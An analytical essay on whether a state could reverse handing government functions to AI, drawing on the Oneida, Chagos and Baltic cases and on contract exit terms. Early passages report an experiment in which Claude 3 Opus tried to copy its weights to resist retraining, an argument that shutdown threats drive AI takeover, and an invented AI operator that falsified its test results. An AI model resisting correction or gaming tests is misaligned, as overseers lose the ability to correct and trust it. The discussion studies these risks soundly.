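Sekatskaya argues that trying to control AI systems by threatening to delete or retrain them will make them less safe. A system with goals for the future can pursue them only if it survives in something like its present form. If it can work out that people will change or delete it when they dislike its goals, it has a reason to hide those goals and, once it is strong enough, to resist. In her view, humanity's ability to turn off a superintelligent AI would be the AI's main reason to take over.

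She cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, when the model had information about training that conflicted with its values, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of cases. Without information about a new training objective, it did so in 0.5 per cent. This is evidence that the prospect of retraining can lead a model to resist. The model held no public office, so the experiment does not show how a system would react to losing one while its weights remained safe.

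Her argument does not support handing over government, let alone permanently, because the rights she proposes do not include a right to govern. If a state made clear in advance that it would not delete an AI system after dismissing it, the system might have less reason to resist dismissal.

People should not promise an AI system permanent control of the grid, although Sekatskaya's reasoning could be extended to support such a promise. If the system needed the grid to achieve its goals, losing it would threaten those goals almost as much as deletion. But a system that would fight removal should not be given control in the first place, just as a candidate for prime minister who would start a civil war if she lost office should not get the job. The promise would also leave people with little protection if the system broke its side of the bargain. Sekatskaya hopes that several AI systems would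 restrain any one that tried to seize control, and she admits that her proposal guarantees nothing. People who had given up their own power would depend on those systems continuing to disagree with each other.

### Handing power to a better judge

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, because future systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people and could decide faster in a crisis. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes without noticing, and ours is probably making some too. An AI system that reasons carefully about ethics and changes its mind when it finds a better argument might avoid such mistakes.

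The potential gain depends on two bold guesses. The essay compares a world run on the correct values, one run on a sensible compromise between moral views, and one that nobody steers towards any particular values. Its guess is that the compromise would be worth less than 10 per cent of the best outcome, and the unsteered world less than 10 per cent of the compromise. Nobody has a way to measure either ratio, but together they imply that leaving the future unsteered would lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value.

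In this essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handover, but only after strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, have stable preferences and real philosophical ability, and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. The invented operator would not qualify, because it falsified its test results. The essay also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention.

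Other parts of the essay favour a permanent transfer. It argues against giving people a veto over AI decisions because, once the AI has better judgement, people will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a beginner could veto his moves. The same reasoning would count against taking back power, since people are most likely to try it when they disagree strongly with what the AI is doing.

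One reply is that removing a decision-maker differs from vetoing its decisions. A chess team can let Carlsen choose every move and still replace him if it discovers that he is throwing games. But even a beginner can see who won a chess game, and ethics has no comparable agreed test of success. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once people are confident in an AI's philosophical ability, they can ask it whether it has found objective moral truths. If their confidence is misplaced, they will be judging the AI by its own answers, like the invented ministers who rely on the operator's briefings to judge the operator.

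The essay responds to the objection that handing power to AI is irreversible by pointing out that people can lock in bad institutions too. It argues that there is no obvious reason why leaving power with people, who may later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which may later pass it back. One reason is that a state that hands its officials' work to AI now may find next year that the officials have gone, and it will need the system's cooperation while it replaces them, whereas a state that keeps its officials can still hand over their work later. This reason is weaker in an emergency that only AI can handle in time, and it would not excuse people who kept power in order to abuse others.

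Bentham's Bulldog also compares the proposal to representative democracy, in which voters already hand decisions to politicians. That comparison supports delegation, but voters can remove politicians at the next election without proving fraud. Mill was sceptical of giving up that power even to a good ruler. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people under a benevolent despot would lose the habit of thinking about public affairs because their opinions would have no effect.

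The essay's preferred route to a handover, giving political rights to digital minds, would be especially hard to classify. Digital minds could become so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. Suppose the invented state has 8 million human voters and gives the vote to 1 million AI systems, whose number doubles every year. After three years the AI systems have half the votes, and after four they have two-thirds. No single agreement transfers power, so there is nothing to rescind and no delegation to revoke. People could regain their majority only with the consent of AI voters or by taking away their votes, which would be a grave wrong if those voters had interests of their own.

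## Have past transfers of governing power been undone?

Peoples have often tried to take governing power back from other governments, though no country has yet had to take it back from an AI system. The Oneida people of New York asked US judges to recognise their authority over land they had bought back, but the judges refused. Mauritius has persuaded Britain to sign a treaty returning the Chagos Islands, although Britain still governs them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, fifty-one years after the Soviet Union annexed them.

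In all three disputes, the side that had lost power claimed the transfer had never been valid. Waiting does not normally make a void transfer valid, but after a long enough delay a court may refuse to do anything about it, as happened to the Oneidas.

### Land the Oneidas bought back

In 1788 the Oneidas ceded nearly all of their six million acres to New York State and kept a reservation of about 300,000. A federal law of 1790 made sales of tribal land invalid unless the federal government approved them, and a treaty of 1794 guaranteed the reservation. New York kept buying Oneida land anyway. President Washington's administration objected, but later ones did not, and federal agents were soon encouraging the Oneidas to move west. By 1920 the tribe held 32 acres in the state.

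In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation bought several plots in the city of Sherrill that lay inside its old reservation and had left tribal ownership in 1805. The tribe ran a petrol station, a shop and a textile business there and refused to pay the city's property tax. It argued that it governed the land because it now held both the ordinary title and the ancient one. Two lower courts agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city by eight votes to one in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005).

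Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion drew on three doctrines. The first was laches, the rule on unjust delay. The second was acquiescence, which comes from boundary disputes between US states. A state that lets its neighbour govern a strip of land for long enough loses that land, even if the neighbour originally had no right to it. The third was impossibility. In 1926 the Court had declined to return land to the Yankton Sioux because it had passed to countless innocent buyers. These doctrines largely overlap with the four bars to rescission.

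New York had governed the area for two centuries, and more than 99 per cent of its residents were not Native American. The Oneidas had not asked a court to return their land until the 1970s. They sued promptly after buying the plots, but Ginsburg held that this could not make up for the earlier delay. She also feared a "checkerboard" of tribal and state authority, in which the tribe might next claim exemption from local building rules. The Court did not let the tribe revive its sovereignty over the plots.

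The ruling left in place a 1985 decision in which the Court had allowed the Oneidas to claim damages for wrongful possession of their land. The Court also pointed out that the federal government can hold land in trust for a tribe, free of local tax, after considering the effect on neighbours and local authorities. The Court objected to the tribe changing on its own who governed the area.

Justice Stevens argued in dissent that only Congress could shrink a reservation or remove its tax immunity, and that the tribe had respected innocent owners by paying them the market price. He found it "perverse" that two centuries of inaction should end the immunity but not a damages claim. He also objected that the Court had decided the case on grounds the city had not preserved for appeal. Stevens did accept laches as a defense, and in 1985 he had wanted to apply it to the damages claim.

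His point about the purchase is good, because it is hard to imagine a way of recovering land that disturbs outsiders less. The majority's fear about building rules was speculative, and Stevens thought the state would probably keep control of those anyway. Souter, who joined the majority, justified the result more directly. He thought a people's claim to sovereignty over a place depends partly on whether it has been there and acted as a sovereign.

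The finding of delay also seems harsh. When the Oneidas sued two counties for rent in 1970, the lower courts dismissed the case, and it could proceed only after the Supreme Court ruled in 1974. For generations before that, they had complained mainly to the federal government, which was supposed to protect them. Miss Allcard's delay counted against her only once she had left the sisterhood and could take independent advice. The Oneidas probably had no comparable opportunity for most of those two centuries.

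A group of Oneidas stayed on the tribe's last 32 acres until a court order evicted them. The federal government sued on their behalf, and a federal appeals court upheld their return in 1920. Ginsburg distinguished that case because those Oneidas had occupied the land continuously. Staying had preserved their claim to those acres, though the tribe lost its claim elsewhere.

### When even money was too disruptive

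Later in 2005, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this kind of damages claim in a case brought by the Cayuga, a neighbouring people, over 64,015 acres. It reversed a trial award of about $248 million, including interest, against New York State. Although the Cayuga would have received only money, the judges thought that any claim based on a continuing right to possess the land would unsettle ownership across a large part of the state.

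The same court went further in *Oneida Indian Nation of New York v. County of Oneida* (2010), which concerned about 250,000 acres. Ordinary laches requires the defendant to show that the claimant delayed unreasonably and that the delay caused harm. The judges accepted that nobody had made findings on either point, and said that "laches" was only a convenient shorthand for the defence they were applying. That defence depended on how much time had passed, how disruptive the claim was and whether it would upset people's justified expectations. The judges also rejected a claim that New York had paid unfairly low prices, even though that claim would have left every sale in place.

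The amount of money at stake helps explain the judges' caution. In the 1970 case, which tested the principle on 872 acres, two counties eventually had to pay $34,964 before interest for two years' use of that land, or about $20 an acre per year. At that rate, 200 years' use of 250,000 acres would cost about $1 billion, although rents in the early years were surely much lower.

Judge Gershon dissented in part, writing that the majority's decision was contrary to the spirit of the Supreme Court's earlier rulings, according to *2nd Circuit rules against Oneida Nation in long running land case*. The Oneida Indian Nation told the Supreme Court that the appeals judges had erased the distinction between having a claim and obtaining a particular remedy, but the Court declined to hear the case. Tulalip News' *Tribe Loses Decades-Old Claim to New York Land* reports that by 2014 the Second Circuit considered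 it well established that such old land claims are "inherently disruptive".

The legal scholar Kathryn Fort argues that these decisions create title for private owners who previously had none. Laches is traditionally a reason to refuse someone a remedy, and does not normally make someone else the owner. Other critics point out that although the new defence sounds general, it is hard to think of anyone but a tribe who would face it.

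The roughly 20,000 private landowners whom the Oneidas once tried to sue had a strong case for protection, since nearly all of them had bought long after the wrong. But New York had made the original purchases itself, and a payment from the state would not have evicted anyone. The Second Circuit still protected the state because of the expectations of people who came later. In rescission cases, judges have usually avoided this result by letting the third party keep the property and making the wrongdoer pay its value.

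The Oneidas later recovered some authority through politics. In 2008 the Interior Department decided to take about 13,000 acres into trust for them, a small part of the old reservation but more than the courts had been willing to restore. In 2013 the tribe, the state and the two counties settled their remaining disputes, and the tribe accepted a limit on future trust land and agreed to share its casino revenue.

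### Islands that Britain kept

Britain used to govern Mauritius and the Chagos Archipelago, a remote group of islands in the Indian Ocean, as a single colony. In the 1960s the United States wanted a military base in the archipelago. Mauritian leaders came to London in September 1965 to negotiate independence. In a note to Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, officials wrote that the aim of his coming meeting with the Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, was to "frighten him with hope". They meant hope that he would get independence, and fear that he would not if he refused to give up the islands.

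The Mauritian ministers agreed. Britain paid £3 million and promised to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It separated them from Mauritius that November, more than two years before Mauritius became independent. By 1973 it had removed all the inhabitants or prevented them from returning after trips away, between 1,500 and 2,000 people in total.

Mauritius and the islanders therefore had separate claims, and the law treated them very differently. In 1982 Britain agreed to pay £4 million into a trust fund for the islanders in full and final settlement, roughly £3,000 for each of about 1,340 people. To receive the money, islanders signed or put their thumbprints on forms giving up further claims. Many could not read, and later said nobody had explained the legal English to them.

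Britain relied on the settlement when islanders sued again. In 2003 a High Court judge dismissed their claims for compensation and a right to return, partly because he thought it an abuse of process to reopen settled claims and partly because too much time had passed. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that islanders who had accepted the settlement money had given up the right to have a court decide whether their removal was lawful.

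Under *Peyman*, someone who affirms a contract without knowing he could rescind it may still rescind it. The islanders had a lawyer in 1982 and knew Britain had expelled them, so the comparison isn't exact. But a thumbprint on an English legal form is weak evidence that someone has understood and accepted the permanent loss of a homeland. The risk that they haven't is greatest when a poor community gives up rights it may never be able to use in return for money it needs immediately.

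Mauritius had more success at the International Court of Justice, which gave an advisory opinion in February 2019 at the UN General Assembly's request. The court found that the 1965 agreement could not count as an international agreement, because Britain controlled the colony that supposedly consented. It also found that Britain had never lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius, because the people of Mauritius had not freely chosen to give up the islands. By 13 votes to one, the judges said that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

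This reasoning goes further than duress in contract law. The court examined the whole relationship and asked whether one side was free to refuse, so it did not have to decide whether Wilson had made an illegitimate threat. Mauritius kept its claim even though it had accepted £3 million and waited until about 1980 to press the matter at the United Nations.

But the opinion was only advisory, and Britain at first rejected it. The General Assembly then voted 116 to six to give Britain six months to leave, and Britain let the deadline pass. Negotiations began in 2022.

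### A treaty waiting for an outsider

A treaty that Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025 recognises Mauritian sovereignty over all the Chagos Islands, including the largest, Diego Garcia, which holds a joint British and American base. Britain would keep the use of Diego Garcia for 99 years, with a possible extension, and Mauritius could resettle the other islands. A party that rescinds often owes the other side an allowance, but here Britain would pay Mauritius to keep using the base. Critics put the cost at £35 billion, but E-International Relations' *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?* (2026) explains that this figure simply adds up 99 years of payments, which the government values at about £3.4 billion in today's money.

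The treaty was not in force at the end of November 2026. According to E-International Relations, the House of Commons voted by 318 to 174 in October 2025 to keep the central clause of the bill needed to implement it. The bill then stalled in the House of Lords in January. President Trump had called the treaty an act of "great stupidity", although his administration had earlier welcomed it. According to Reuters' *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026), a British spokesperson said in February that Britain had not paused the process but would not proceed without American support.

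On 4 November 2026 the two prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) notes that the British account of the meeting gave no date for ratification. Later that month the Mauritian foreign minister said that if December passed without a plan, his government would have to choose another course, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026).

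Opponents of the treaty rely partly on a 1966 agreement in which Britain told the United States that the islands would remain under British sovereignty. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that this misreads the agreement's purpose. As a matter of fairness, the United States resembles a good-faith purchaser even less, because it asked for the base and knew that Britain was detaching the islands from a colony to provide it. Its objection has still delayed the islands' return more effectively than many innocent buyers could have.

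allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* blames this partly on Mauritius, which gave up its leverage by repeatedly promising that the base could stay. That seems a little unfair, since Mauritius had no means of removing the base, and Britain would hardly have signed without it. The concession made reversal more likely on paper, but left its timing in other people's hands.

The islanders are divided over the treaty. Bertrice Pompe, who was born on Diego Garcia, objected that it excluded Chagossians and briefly obtained an injunction on the morning of the signing (TRT World's *'Completing decolonisation'*). The House of Lords later voted to require a referendum of Chagossians, but the Commons removed the requirement. In October 2026 the acting president of Mauritius spoke of his country's responsibilities towards Chagossians (Anews' *Mauritius says Chagos sovereignty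 brings responsibilities toward Chagossians* (2026)). So the treaty could return the islands to Mauritius without giving the people who once lived there any say in how Mauritius governs the islands.

### Three states that never quite disappeared

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940. New assemblies, elected under occupation from lists of approved candidates, asked for their countries to join the Soviet Union, which admitted them in August. Most other countries did not accept these requests as consent. The US government announced on 23 July, before the annexation was complete, that it would not recognise the annexation.

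The old states survived in part abroad, where their diplomats kept working in Washington and a few other capitals without a government to report to. Ernst Jaakson, who had joined Estonia's foreign service in 1919, represented it in New York throughout the Soviet period and became its ambassador to the United States in 1991. Countries that had never withdrawn recognition did not need to recognise the three states again. They signed memoranda to resume exchanging diplomats, as Window on Eurasia (2021) describes.

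The Baltic central banks had deposited some of their gold reserves in London, and Britain froze them in 1940. In the late 1960s it sold the gold and used the money to compensate British people who had lost property to the Soviet Union. In 1992 it agreed to give the three Baltic countries an equal amount of gold. They could recover what they were owed because gold is easily replaced and Britain was still solvent, as with the ordinary shares that Tamblyn discusses.

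At home, the restored states could use the separate governments that the Soviet Union had kept in each republic under Moscow's control. Estonia's declaration of national independence on 20 August 1991, one of those Kerikmäe lists, came from the Supreme Council, a legislature inherited from the Soviet system. Local people already staffed most of the ministries, schools and courts. The restored states mainly had to build what Moscow had kept for itself, such as armies, border guards, currencies and most of a foreign service. Estonia used its recovered gold to help back a new currency in June 1992.

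Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania claimed to be the same states that had existed in 1940, and most other countries agreed. But *Illegal Annexation and State Continuity* (Mälksoo, 2022) shows that this did not restore everything they had lost. Latvia revived its pre-war constitution, while Estonia and Lithuania wrote new ones. All three temporarily kept Soviet-era laws because most of their pre-war laws no longer suited them. Germany accepted that these were the pre-war states but preferred not to revive its pre-war treaties with them. Land that Estonia and Latvia had lost to Soviet Russia in the 1940s stayed in Russia.

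Mälksoo therefore separates a state's status from its rights. A state either is or isn't the same state as before, but its old rights can return in whole or in part. Recognising it as the same state creates a presumption that its rights should return, which weakens as the interruption gets longer. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi takes the opposite view, that a state's identity is only shorthand for whichever of its rights and duties still apply. Mälksoo replies that nobody can decide which old rights are in question without first deciding whose they were. His approach resembles Tamblyn's two-stage scheme for contracts, and it worked reasonably well in the Baltic states.

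### Owners, tenants and new residents

The restored states still had to decide what to do about people who had built their lives under Soviet rule. Mälksoo explains that, as a general principle, they returned nationalised property to its pre-war owners or their heirs. But families had lived in some of the nationalised homes for decades, often in good faith. The Baltic parliaments gave many owners their buildings back and temporarily limited the rent they could charge.

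This is nearly the reverse of the Oneida decisions, in which the current owners kept the land and the earlier owners received nothing. It seems a fair compromise, although it was hard on tenants once the limits ended. The compromise was easier to reach because the Soviet state had owned most of the property, so governments seldom had to take a home from someone who had paid the full market price.

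Citizenship caused more difficulty. Hundreds of thousands of people had moved to Estonia and Latvia from elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Both countries restored citizenship to those who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants, while most newcomers had to apply. In 1992 about a third of Estonia's residents had no confirmed citizenship. They could stay but not vote in national elections. Lithuania, which had fewer newcomers, let nearly all permanent residents become citizens.

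A government that insists on restoring the exact position from before a transfer can wrong people who arrived or were born afterwards. If the Baltic republics had never legally joined the Soviet Union, it was logical to treat Soviet migrants as foreigners. But treating a child born to migrants in Tallinn in 1975 as a foreigner penalised her for an annexation she had no part in. *State Continuity and its Consequences* (2003) lists the legal position of Russian-speaking minorities among the most pressing problems that followed independence.

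### Comparing the three

| | Oneida land | Chagos Islands | Baltic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The tribe sold land to New York, mostly without the federal approval the law required | Mauritian ministers agreed under British rule; many islanders settled in 1982 | Assemblies elected under occupation asked to join the Soviet Union |
| Delay | 192 years between losing the Sherrill plots and starting to buy them back | 53 years from detachment to the court's opinion | 51 years |
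| Could the old position return? | Only in places, since other people now lived there | Mostly, apart from the base and the lost community | Statehood could, but not all the old laws, borders and treaties |
| Outsiders | Thousands of private owners and local governments | The United States | Tenants, Soviet-era residents and other states |
| Result | No sovereignty through the courts; some land later held in trust | A signed treaty, not yet in force | Independence |

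Neither delay nor the strength of the legal argument explains the results by itself. The Baltic and Chagos disputes lasted about equally long, yet the three Baltic states are independent and Britain still governs the Chagos Islands. The Baltic states regained independence without an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which Mauritius had.

Population made a large difference to whether power could be restored. In the last Soviet census, in 1989, Estonians were about 62 per cent of Estonia's people, Lithuanians about 80 per cent of Lithuania's, and Latvians just over half of Latvia's. These majorities could hold elections and take over ministries without displacing anyone. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people around Sherrill were Native American, so restoring the tribe's old authority there would have put a small minority in charge of everyone else. The invented state is much closer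 to the Baltic countries in this respect, because its own people still live there in year 5.

The legal arguments seem to have mattered mainly by preserving claims until circumstances changed. Many countries refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, so the independence movements there could present themselves as restoring old states instead of breaking up an existing one. But in fifty years, that refusal had not removed any Soviet troops. *State Continuity in the Light of Estonian Treaties Concluded before World War II* describes the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 as the impetus for formal liberation. If the Soviet government had remained strong, the same claim might have gone unfulfilled for another generation.

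Britain never collapsed, so Mauritius had to persuade it. Mauritius already had a vote at the United Nations and lawyers who could bring cases, and it made the status quo increasingly embarrassing for Britain. This pressure led to a treaty, but Britain could still decide when to carry it out, and chose to wait for the United States.

Claimants also did better when they accepted less than full restoration. Mauritius agreed to a foreign base, and the Oneidas agreed to a limit on their trust land. Latvia let Russia keep operating a large military radar at Skrunda until 1998, four years after most Russian troops had left, and Russia switched it off on time. Insisting on full restoration might have delayed or prevented each of these agreements, although such concessions become dangerous if nobody can enforce their time limits.

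The Baltic countries could still govern themselves after fifty-one years of outside control, so five years of AI control need not destroy the invented state's ability to do so. But local people ran the Baltic schools, courts and power stations for most of that time, even if Moscow gave the orders, whereas the invented state's officials stopped doing the work. If Moscow had replaced nearly all the local staff with machines that only it could operate, the Baltic countries would have found it much harder to govern themselves after independence in 1991.

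Outsiders can sometimes lend a country the capacity it lacks. Mälksoo notes that after 79 per cent of East Timor's voters chose independence from Indonesia in 1999, the United Nations set up a temporary administration to help the country learn to govern itself. If only one state had handed its institutions to AI, its neighbours might similarly lend it tax officials and engineers, but they couldn't if they had all handed over their own institutions too.

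### People on both sides

These cases have a more basic limitation as a guide to AI, because people held the power that others wanted back. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius, but they did not storm the Lithuanian parliament, which unarmed crowds had surrounded. During the coup attempt that August, members of an elite KGB unit refused to attack the Russian parliament in Moscow. An AI system that controlled weapons or a power grid might also refuse an order to use them against people, but nobody could count on it having a soldier's reasons to refuse.

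People who hold power also grow old, lose elections and change their minds. Wilson's government took the Chagos Islands, and a later government of the same party signed the treaty to return them. British officials had recorded what they were doing, and the state opened many of the files after thirty years, which gave the islanders and Mauritius some of their best evidence. An AI operator might keep better records but never release them, and its system could stay in place long after a human official would have retired.

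In the early 1990s Lithuania got most of its electricity from a nuclear plant at Ignalina. The staff were mainly Russian speakers who had come during Soviet rule, and most of them stayed. They had homes nearby and could become citizens, so the new government could keep the reactors running by offering them a future in the country. The invented state would have to make a similar bargain with the operator's engineers, if there were any, or with a system whose interests it might not understand.

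Everyone in these disputes kept some power to act. The Oneidas had enough money to buy land and hire lawyers, and the islanders could go to court in London. The Baltic states had diplomats, emigrants and friendly governments beyond Soviet reach. A complete worldwide trust handover would leave no place outside the system from which people could support a claim.

The cases are also a biased sample, because recorded attempts to recover power come mainly from peoples who survived to make them. Many conquered peoples lost their language, institutions or lives, leaving nobody to bring a claim. Three disputes that lasted long enough to reach courts and parliaments cannot show how often a transfer of power becomes permanent.

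## What would keep a handover reversible, and when is that worth the cost?

The Baltic states regained independence with most of their local officials still at work, although nobody had planned it that way. A government that is thinking of hiring an AI operator can plan for it. Before it signs, it still has staff who can check the operator's claims, and it can refuse terms it dislikes. It can use that position to guard against each of the four bars to rescission:

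| Bar | What the state can arrange in advance |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | Expiry dates, fresh consent to renewals, and a term saying that continued use waives nothing |
| Delay | An agreement that stops time running |
| Impossibility of restoration | Retained staff, independent records, rehearsals and a handover in stages |
| Third-party rights | A public register warning that the state may reopen what the system grants |

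### Terms to agree before signing

The invented state probably lost its right to rescind through the extension in year 4. If the agreement had instead expired after three years, and only parliament could renew it, after seeing results from tests run by someone other than the operator, parliament would have consented again on sound information or, more likely, refused.

An expiry date is useful only if the state can manage without the operator when the date arrives. Otherwise parliament will renew the agreement to keep essential services running.

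The agreement could also provide that the state gives up no rights by continuing to use the service. Most large contracts have a waiver clause, as the UK Government's *Model Services Agreement* does, but English judges read these clauses narrowly. In *Tele2 v Post Office* (2009), a supplier failed to provide guarantees it had promised, and the Post Office carried on with the contract for almost a year before trying to terminate it. A clause said that delay or forbearance would not count as a waiver. The Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had nevertheless chosen to keep the contract by carrying on with it.

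A more specific term would have a better chance. It could list what the state may do while it investigates, such as paying for essential services, and say that only a signed statement made after legal advice counts as affirmation. Even then, if ministers asked for five more years of service, a judge might find that they had abandoned the protection.

Lawyers deal with delay through a standstill agreement, in which both sides accept that a certain period will not count towards any time limit or as evidence of unreasonable delay. The invented state could have proposed one in year 3, but the operator might have refused. A clause in the original agreement that stopped the clock when the state gave notice of an investigation would have been safer. But such a clause binds only the operator, and officials will still leave and outsiders will still acquire rights while the clock is stopped.

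### Exit plans and step-in rights

Banks already have to prepare for a similar problem, because many of them depend on computers owned by a few cloud companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how banks and other financial firms use outside computing services. Under article 28, a firm must be able to end such a contract if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks it, shows weaknesses in managing risk, or makes it impossible for regulators to supervise the firm.

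The act requires more when the service supports a critical or important function. The firm must have an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulations or harming its service to clients. The plan must also identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Article 29 requires firms to consider, before signing, whether they could easily replace the supplier. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves.

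*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* requires firms to have a separate exit plan for each contract, with a realistic timetable, and to keep enough skill and knowledge to oversee the contract effectively.

These rules would have exposed the invented agreement's main defect before year 0, because ministers would have had to explain how they could run taxes, benefits and electricity without the operator. But the rules don't fully solve the problem, because overseeing a contract takes far fewer people than doing the work, and a bank can comply by planning a move to another supplier. If the new supplier's system uses the same AI model, the move would not end a trust handover.

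Compliance is another difficulty. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) reported in its guide to cloud services that it had found deficiencies in how banks outsource computing services, which the banks still needed to fix.

Governments sometimes make suppliers stay on too. The US rule *2137.102 Policy* covers an insurance contract with the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The contractor must continue the service without interruption after termination, unless the agency caused the termination by failing to pay its premiums on time. In return, the agency pays the reasonable costs of the changeover. A few months may be enough to replace an insurer, but if the invented state started with 200 officials, it would need its operator for up to sixteen years, and people would depend on the operator's restraint throughout.

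Some contracts let the customer take over the service. According to DLA Piper's *Termination and Step In Rights*, these step-in rights allow the customer, or someone it nominates, to run the service in specified circumstances, using the supplier's staff, equipment and intellectual property. Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* notes that customers ask for them because compensation does not address the poor service itself. The sample wording in Law Insider's *Step-in Action Sample Clauses* requires the supplier to give all reasonable assistance and excuses it from any duties that the takeover prevents it from performing.

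Step-in rights also appear in emergency service contracts, such as NW Fire Control's *Deed of Contract for Mobilising System Solution* (2025), which covers the system that sends out fire crews in north-west England. But according to an article on JD Supra, where law firms publish advice, customers often include them as boilerplate without asking whether they could really take over.

That criticism applies especially to AI. Step-in works when a customer can direct the supplier's staff. An AI operator may have few staff, and the equipment the state would take over includes the system it no longer trusts. The state would need at least its own engineers, the passwords, and a copy of the software. A third party could hold that copy in escrow. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), which is meant for complex services worth more than £20 million, covers escrow arrangements.

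Rescinding the contract might also undo all these clauses, including the operator's promise to help with the exit. English judges treat arbitration clauses as separate agreements that can survive, but the state should not assume they would do the same for a promise to keep a power grid running. It would be safer for parliament to impose that duty by law, so that it doesn't depend on the contract.

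### The ballots Humboldt County still had

People trying to undo a system's decisions need to know what it decided and what it should have decided. Humboldt County, California, counted its votes in the November 2008 election with software called GEMS. Volunteers from the Humboldt County Election Transparency Project also scanned all the paper ballots on an ordinary scanner and counted them with their own software. This took 65 hours and found 216 more ballots than the official count (Zinner 2026, *The Reversal Gap*).

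One volunteer traced 197 of the ballots to a single precinct in Eureka. On 1 December, hours after the county registrar had certified the official count, he told her it was wrong. The county had scanned these postal ballots before the election, and they had appeared in an earlier report. GEMS then deleted them because of a flaw that could erase the first batch of ballots when someone deleted a later one. The manufacturer had known about the flaw since 2004 and had quietly given some counties a workaround. California later withdrew its approval of the version Humboldt used.

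The county's usual checks could not have found the error. The software's log contained no trace of the missing ballots. The compulsory audit was a hand count of 1 per cent of precincts, but it covered only votes cast at polling stations. The volunteers succeeded because they could count the original ballots without using GEMS, and the county registrar had the authority to correct the result.

The correction changed no winner, as the North Coast Journal reported at the time, and about 20 of the dropped ballots were still unidentified. A month later the project found that the county had also counted 57 ballots twice (Eureka Times Standard, *New error found in county election results*, 2009).

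Assessing a disability claim is harder than counting ballots, which should give the same number whoever does it. Two experienced officials may disagree about a claim even with all the evidence, and without the evidence they can't reconsider it at all. The UK Government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025) requires a supplier to keep records detailed enough for the government or a new supplier to understand how it provides the service. These records are useful, but the supplier holds them. Humboldt's experience suggests that the state should also hold its own copy of every application and the evidence behind it, in a form that the operator cannot change.

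Zinner contrasts two other cases. In the first, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades in August 2020, and nearly 40 per cent were lower than schools had recommended. Four days later the government let students have the school's grade if it was higher. It could act quickly because it already had a school assessment for every student, although those assessments were often too generous.

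Michigan had no such fallback. For 22 months, its MiDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. The state restored human review for new cases in August 2015, but this did not cancel the debts MiDAS had already imposed, and many of the people who owed them had missed the deadline to appeal. The state's auditor reviewed about 22,000 of the cases and found that about 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

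### How many officials should a state keep?

If each four-year training course triples the number of officials, a state that had 10,000 must keep about 1,111 (one-ninth) to return to that number within eight years, or about 3,334 (one-third) to return to it within four.

The table adds an invented salary of 50,000 per official. Its last column shows how many officials the state would need if their numbers grew only as fast as the number of American air traffic controllers did after the 1981 strike, by a factor of about 2.4 every four years.

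| Time allowed to rebuild | Officials to keep | Yearly cost (invented) | Officials to keep at the controllers' pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3,334 | 167 million | 4,100 |
| 8 years | 1,111 | 56 million | 1,700 |
| 12 years | 371 | 19 million | 690 |

The invented state pays its operator about 400 million a year, so a reserve of 1,111 officials would add 14 per cent to its bill. Cutting the rebuilding time from eight years to four would cost another 111 million a year. That might be worth paying for grid engineers, since a country can't go eight years without electricity, but not for every tax office. The reserve would also need the right mix of skills, since tax inspectors can't do the work of grid engineers.

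The 1,111 officials could keep their skills by deciding a random 11 per cent of tax and benefit cases, which would also give the state an independent check on the system.

Engineers can't run 11 per cent of a grid in the same way, but they can rehearse manual control. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. The invented state could run one district by hand for a week each year to learn how long the changeover took and which jobs its staff no longer knew how to do.

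In a staged handover, the state would expand the AI's role only after these rehearsals succeeded. It might start with simple tax returns, add benefits only after officials had successfully taken the tax work back for a month, and hand over the grid last, if at all. It would also keep its staff until each stage had succeeded. But it would wait longer for any savings and pay twice for some of the work in the meantime.

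### Warning people that their rights may change

Because the good-faith purchaser rule protects only people without notice, the state could warn in a public register that it may reopen any right the system grants. Someone who bought land after reading the warning could hardly claim that a later review surprised him.

But a permanent warning would make land hard to sell or borrow against, and it would be unfair to pensioners, who have nowhere else to apply. A time limit would reduce both problems. Suppose land titles and long permits became final two years after the system granted them, and the state promised not to reclaim pension payments from anyone who had been honest. If the system granted 80,000 rights of all kinds each year, no more than 160,000 would be open to review at any one time. By the end of year 5, the other 240,000 of the 400,000 rights granted would be secure.

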